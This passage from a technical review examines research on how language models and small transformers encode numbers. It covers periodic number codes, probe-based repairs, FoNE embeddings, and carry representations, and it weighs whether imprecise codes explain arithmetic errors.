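The sine-wave probe recovers nearly every single-token number from 0 to 999, and the few it decodes incorrectly may help explain arithmetic errors. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* counts how many of each model's errors involved at least one incorrectly decoded operand. The addition problems used operands from 1 to 499, and the subtraction problems used numbers up to 999.

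| Model | Sums wrong | Wrong sums with a misread operand | Wrong differences with a misread operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 39.1% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 21.3% | 29.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 41.2% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

The researchers conclude that imprecise vectors explain a large portion of the errors. This conclusion fits the OLMo models much better than the Llama models, and even in OLMo the probe read both operands correctly for most errors.

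Some errors will also contain misread numbers by chance, and for Llama 3 1B we can calculate how many. Of the four numbers it misread (0, 4, 977 and 999), only the number 4 could appear in the addition problems. It appears in about 0.4% of pairs but 4.6% of errors, more than ten times the share expected by chance. In subtraction, 4, 977 and 999 appear in about 0.6% of pairs and 0.4% of errors, so there is no sign of an effect.

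The researchers then adjusted the vectors of the four misread numbers until they matched the probe's pattern, and left the rest of the model unchanged. On problems with one of these numbers as an operand or the answer, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplication.

This experiment comes closest to changing only the number code, because the layers that do the arithmetic stayed the same. But each of the four numbers already had its own vector before the repair, so the model could in principle tell them apart. The new vectors probably helped by matching the pattern that later layers had learned to process. The researchers call the experiment anecdotal in scale, and it can't show much about the middle digits of long numbers.

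### Training on size and training on comparison

Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models to pick the larger of two numbers written in different notations. In one version, they trained the models only to write the correct answer. In the other, they also attached a linear probe to a late layer and penalized the model when the probe picked the wrong number. The table shows the accuracy of the written answers.

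| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the probe's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50.00% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.00% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.19% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.81% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.44% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.81% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.06% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
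| Average | 57.33% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

Ordinary fine-tuning, which set no target for the number code, removed about four fifths of the errors. The penalty removed more than a third of the remaining errors on average, although Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got slightly worse.

Yuchi and colleagues take this gain as evidence that better internal knowledge of numbers leads to better answers, but it seems to come mostly from learning to compare the numbers. The probe's target is the answer to the question, so the penalty trains the comparison as well as the representation. They also tried penalizing errors in the predicted sizes, which is a more direct test of resolution, and found no improvement.

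### Codes that form during training

*Convergent Evolution* investigates where periodic number codes come from. It trained networks of about 300 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text, varying the text, the type of network and the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). It then tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its input vector. In the table, a score of 0 means chance and 100 means perfect.

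| Network and optimizer | Numbers in the training text | Score for the remainder after division by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon | Unchanged | 85.4 |
| Transformer, AdamW | Unchanged | 72.1 |
| Transformer, Muon | At most one number per sequence | 45.0 |
| Transformer, Muon | Swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Transformer, Muon | Replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |
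| LSTM, AdamW | Unchanged | About 0 |

Every network in the table, even those that scored at chance, had clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its vectors for numbers with the same last digit were so scattered that the groups overlapped. Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, made the remainders readable.

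Readable remainders may also help a model learn arithmetic. When the researchers fine-tuned two of these transformers on six- and nine-digit addition, the one trained on unchanged text learned much faster than the one trained on random numbers. This doesn't show that the number code caused the difference, because random numbers would have disrupted everything else the second model could learn about numbers.

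The researchers also trained transformers on addition alone. When operands had up to nine digits, and so took up to three tokens each, both optimizers, Muon and AdamW, produced vectors with nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When sums went up to 999 and every number was a single token, the result depended on the optimizer and the random starting point. Muon produced peaks at unrelated periods and scores near chance. With AdamW, one run eventually learned to solve new sums and another never did.

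Training on the longer sums encourages a periodic code because their tokens wrap around at 1,000. In 482,750 + 139,612 = 622,362, the last tokens sum to 1,362, so the model must write 362 and carry 1. This is addition on a circle of 1,000 numbers, which favours periods that divide 1,000. Sums up to 999 never wrap around, so they don't favour any particular period.

The periods also changed with the number system. Training on addition in base 15 produced readable remainders for 3, 5 and 15, while training in base 16 produced none. In these experiments, the calculation shaped the code, so a periodic code in a successful model can be a result of learning to add as well as a cause of it.

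In 2024, Zhou and colleagues found that models trained from scratch on addition were less accurate than pre-trained ones, and that giving them only the pre-trained number vectors fixed this. Each number was a single token with its own vector, so even random vectors would have been enough to tell the numbers apart. The pre-trained vectors must have helped mainly by making addition easier to learn.

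### A designed code for whole numbers

Largely the same group then designed a code by hand. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) turns each number into a single token whose vector has one circle for every power of ten, with two entries per circle.

The answer instead uses a digit-wise code, in which each digit has a pair of entries in the model's final hidden state. The network therefore has to convert one code into the other, and it writes the whole answer in one step.

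The researchers trained transformers from random weights with this code and with three alternatives. The decimals had up to six digits, three of them after the point. The subtraction problems used numbers of up to five digits, and the products had up to eight digits.

| Number code | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
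| Llama 3 tokens of up to three digits | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal, one vector scaled by the number's value | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

A lack of resolution explains xVal's failure well, but not the lower scores of the two ordinary tokenizers, which give the network every digit exactly. FoNE also removes the need to gather digits across tokens, keeps each decimal place in a fixed part of the vector, and trains all the digits of the answer at once. Any of these differences could make multiplication easier to learn.

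FoNE also needed less training data, which suggests that it makes addition easier to learn. It reached 99% accuracy on decimal addition with 6,400 examples, while the digit and Llama tokenizers needed 409,600. Zhou and colleagues also report that a 38-million-parameter transformer with FoNE outperformed a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters.

When the researchers replaced the number code's base period of 10 with 5, accuracy on decimal addition fell from 100% to 1.52%. They attribute the errors to pairs of digits such as 2 and 7, which have the same remainder when divided by 5. Using base periods of 2, 5 and 10 together worked about as well as using 10 alone.

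The other experiment stored each digit as a plain value in one entry, so 567 became [5, 6, 7]. Accuracy on decimal addition reached 99.3% after 100 passes through the training data, while FoNE did better after six. The model often wrote 9 instead of 8. Networks rescale their hidden states, which makes the values for 888,888 and 999,999 nearly identical. These results show that a poor number code can cause digit errors that match the information it loses, but not that ordinary language models have such a code.

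The 64-bit format the researchers used holds about 15 decimal digits, so the angles for longer numbers can be wrong. They suggest splitting such numbers into groups of five digits, giving each group its own circles and joining the results into one vector. A 60-digit number then takes 120 entries. An eight-layer transformer trained this way on 60-digit addition averaged 97.42% accuracy across operand lengths. One hidden state can therefore supply far more digits than probes could recover from Llama 3.2 1B, if training requires it to.

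An exact code for long numbers doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* tested six ways of building a bias for addition into a model, including an encoder with circles for powers of ten. Many let the model handle longer numbers, but accuracy still collapsed on numbers much longer than those in training.

### The same network with a different training signal

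Bai and colleagues kept the same two-layer transformer but changed what it learned from. Before the change, it had never learned four of the eight answer digits in four-digit multiplication. It got about 81% of all digits right and did not improve even after 60 passes through the data. If it always got the four learned digits right, it must have got the other four right about 62% of the time on average, so it had apparently found partial rules for them.

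To find out which digits each network used, the researchers changed one operand digit at a time and measured the effect on the network's scores for each answer digit. In the network trained with written steps that were gradually removed, the operand digits affected the answer digits that depend on them. In the ordinary network, some operand digits had no effect on middle digits that depend on them. An imprecisely represented digit should still have some effect on the answer, so the ordinary network seems not to have used some of the digits it needed.

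The successful network spreads the partial products over several positions, so no single state has to hold them all. In its first layer, attention heads each attend to a pair of digits and store information about their product. The second layer retrieves the products needed for each answer digit. For the hundreds digit of 4821 × 3975, these include 8 × 5, 2 × 7 and 1 × 9.

Bai and colleagues then trained the same two-layer design without written steps but with a second target. At each answer digit, two attention heads had to supply the column's total, including the incoming carry. This network got 99% of products right. It learned the outermost digits first and the middle ones last.

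The original failure therefore can't come from a fixed limit on how precisely a network of this size represents numbers, because both versions received the same digits and had hidden states of the same size. The extra target showed the network which total to compute, but it also rewarded an accurate total, so it may have made the network represent that total more precisely. The network trained with disappearing steps got every product right without a direct reward for this kind of accuracy, so learning what to compute was probably more important.

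The successful network also developed a more orderly code. In the states it used to write an answer, the ten digits formed two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd digits. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 described this arrangement almost perfectly. The ordinary network showed no obvious pattern. As with the addition models, the orderly code could be a result of successful training rather than its cause.

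*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* argues that written steps help only partly, because they leave the digits in a single line. Training with such steps was still enough for a model to learn four-digit multiplication, so the single line may make multiplication harder to learn but doesn't make it impossible.

### A free position for the carry

Adding spaces between digits changes neither the numbers nor the training target. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* reports 89% accuracy with spaces in the best of three training runs, and 80% and 78% in the other two. Without spaces, accuracy was 1% in a single run. The researchers used a million examples and made sure problems with many carries were well represented.

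A language model predicts each token at the position before it. Putting spaces between the answer digits therefore lets the network compute each digit at a space, instead of at a position that also has to represent the previous digit. The researchers consider this a plausible reason for the improvement but have not tested it. The spaces also give the network more positions for computation and could help it line up the columns.

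If the improvement comes from the free position, part of the problem may have been that one hidden state had to hold several quantities. Wen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for noisy carries in addition. In that case, the spaces might make the carry more precise as well as easier to learn, but the experiment can't separate these effects.

The network with spaces develops a clear code for the carry. Its states at the spaces lie on a ring, and the angle corresponds to the incoming carry, from 0 to 30. To test whether the network uses this code, the researchers copied the state at one space from a problem with a carry of 5 into a problem with a carry of 10, matching the column sums of the two problems whenever possible. For the thousands digit, copying the state after the fifth of the six layers changed the answer to the one expected for a carry of 5 in 84% of cases. Because the column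 sums matched, the copied state could hold the carry already added to the column sum, rather than the carry alone.

The remaining off-by-one errors were mostly in the two middle digits. The researchers suggest that either the carry or the answer digit's position on its circle was slightly wrong. If the 31 possible carries were spaced evenly around a full ring, neighbours would be less than 12 degrees apart, compared with 36 degrees for digits, so the same noise would mix up carries more easily than digits. Imprecision is therefore a plausible cause of the errors that remain once the network has learned to multiply, even if it doesn't explain why the network without spaces failed to learn.
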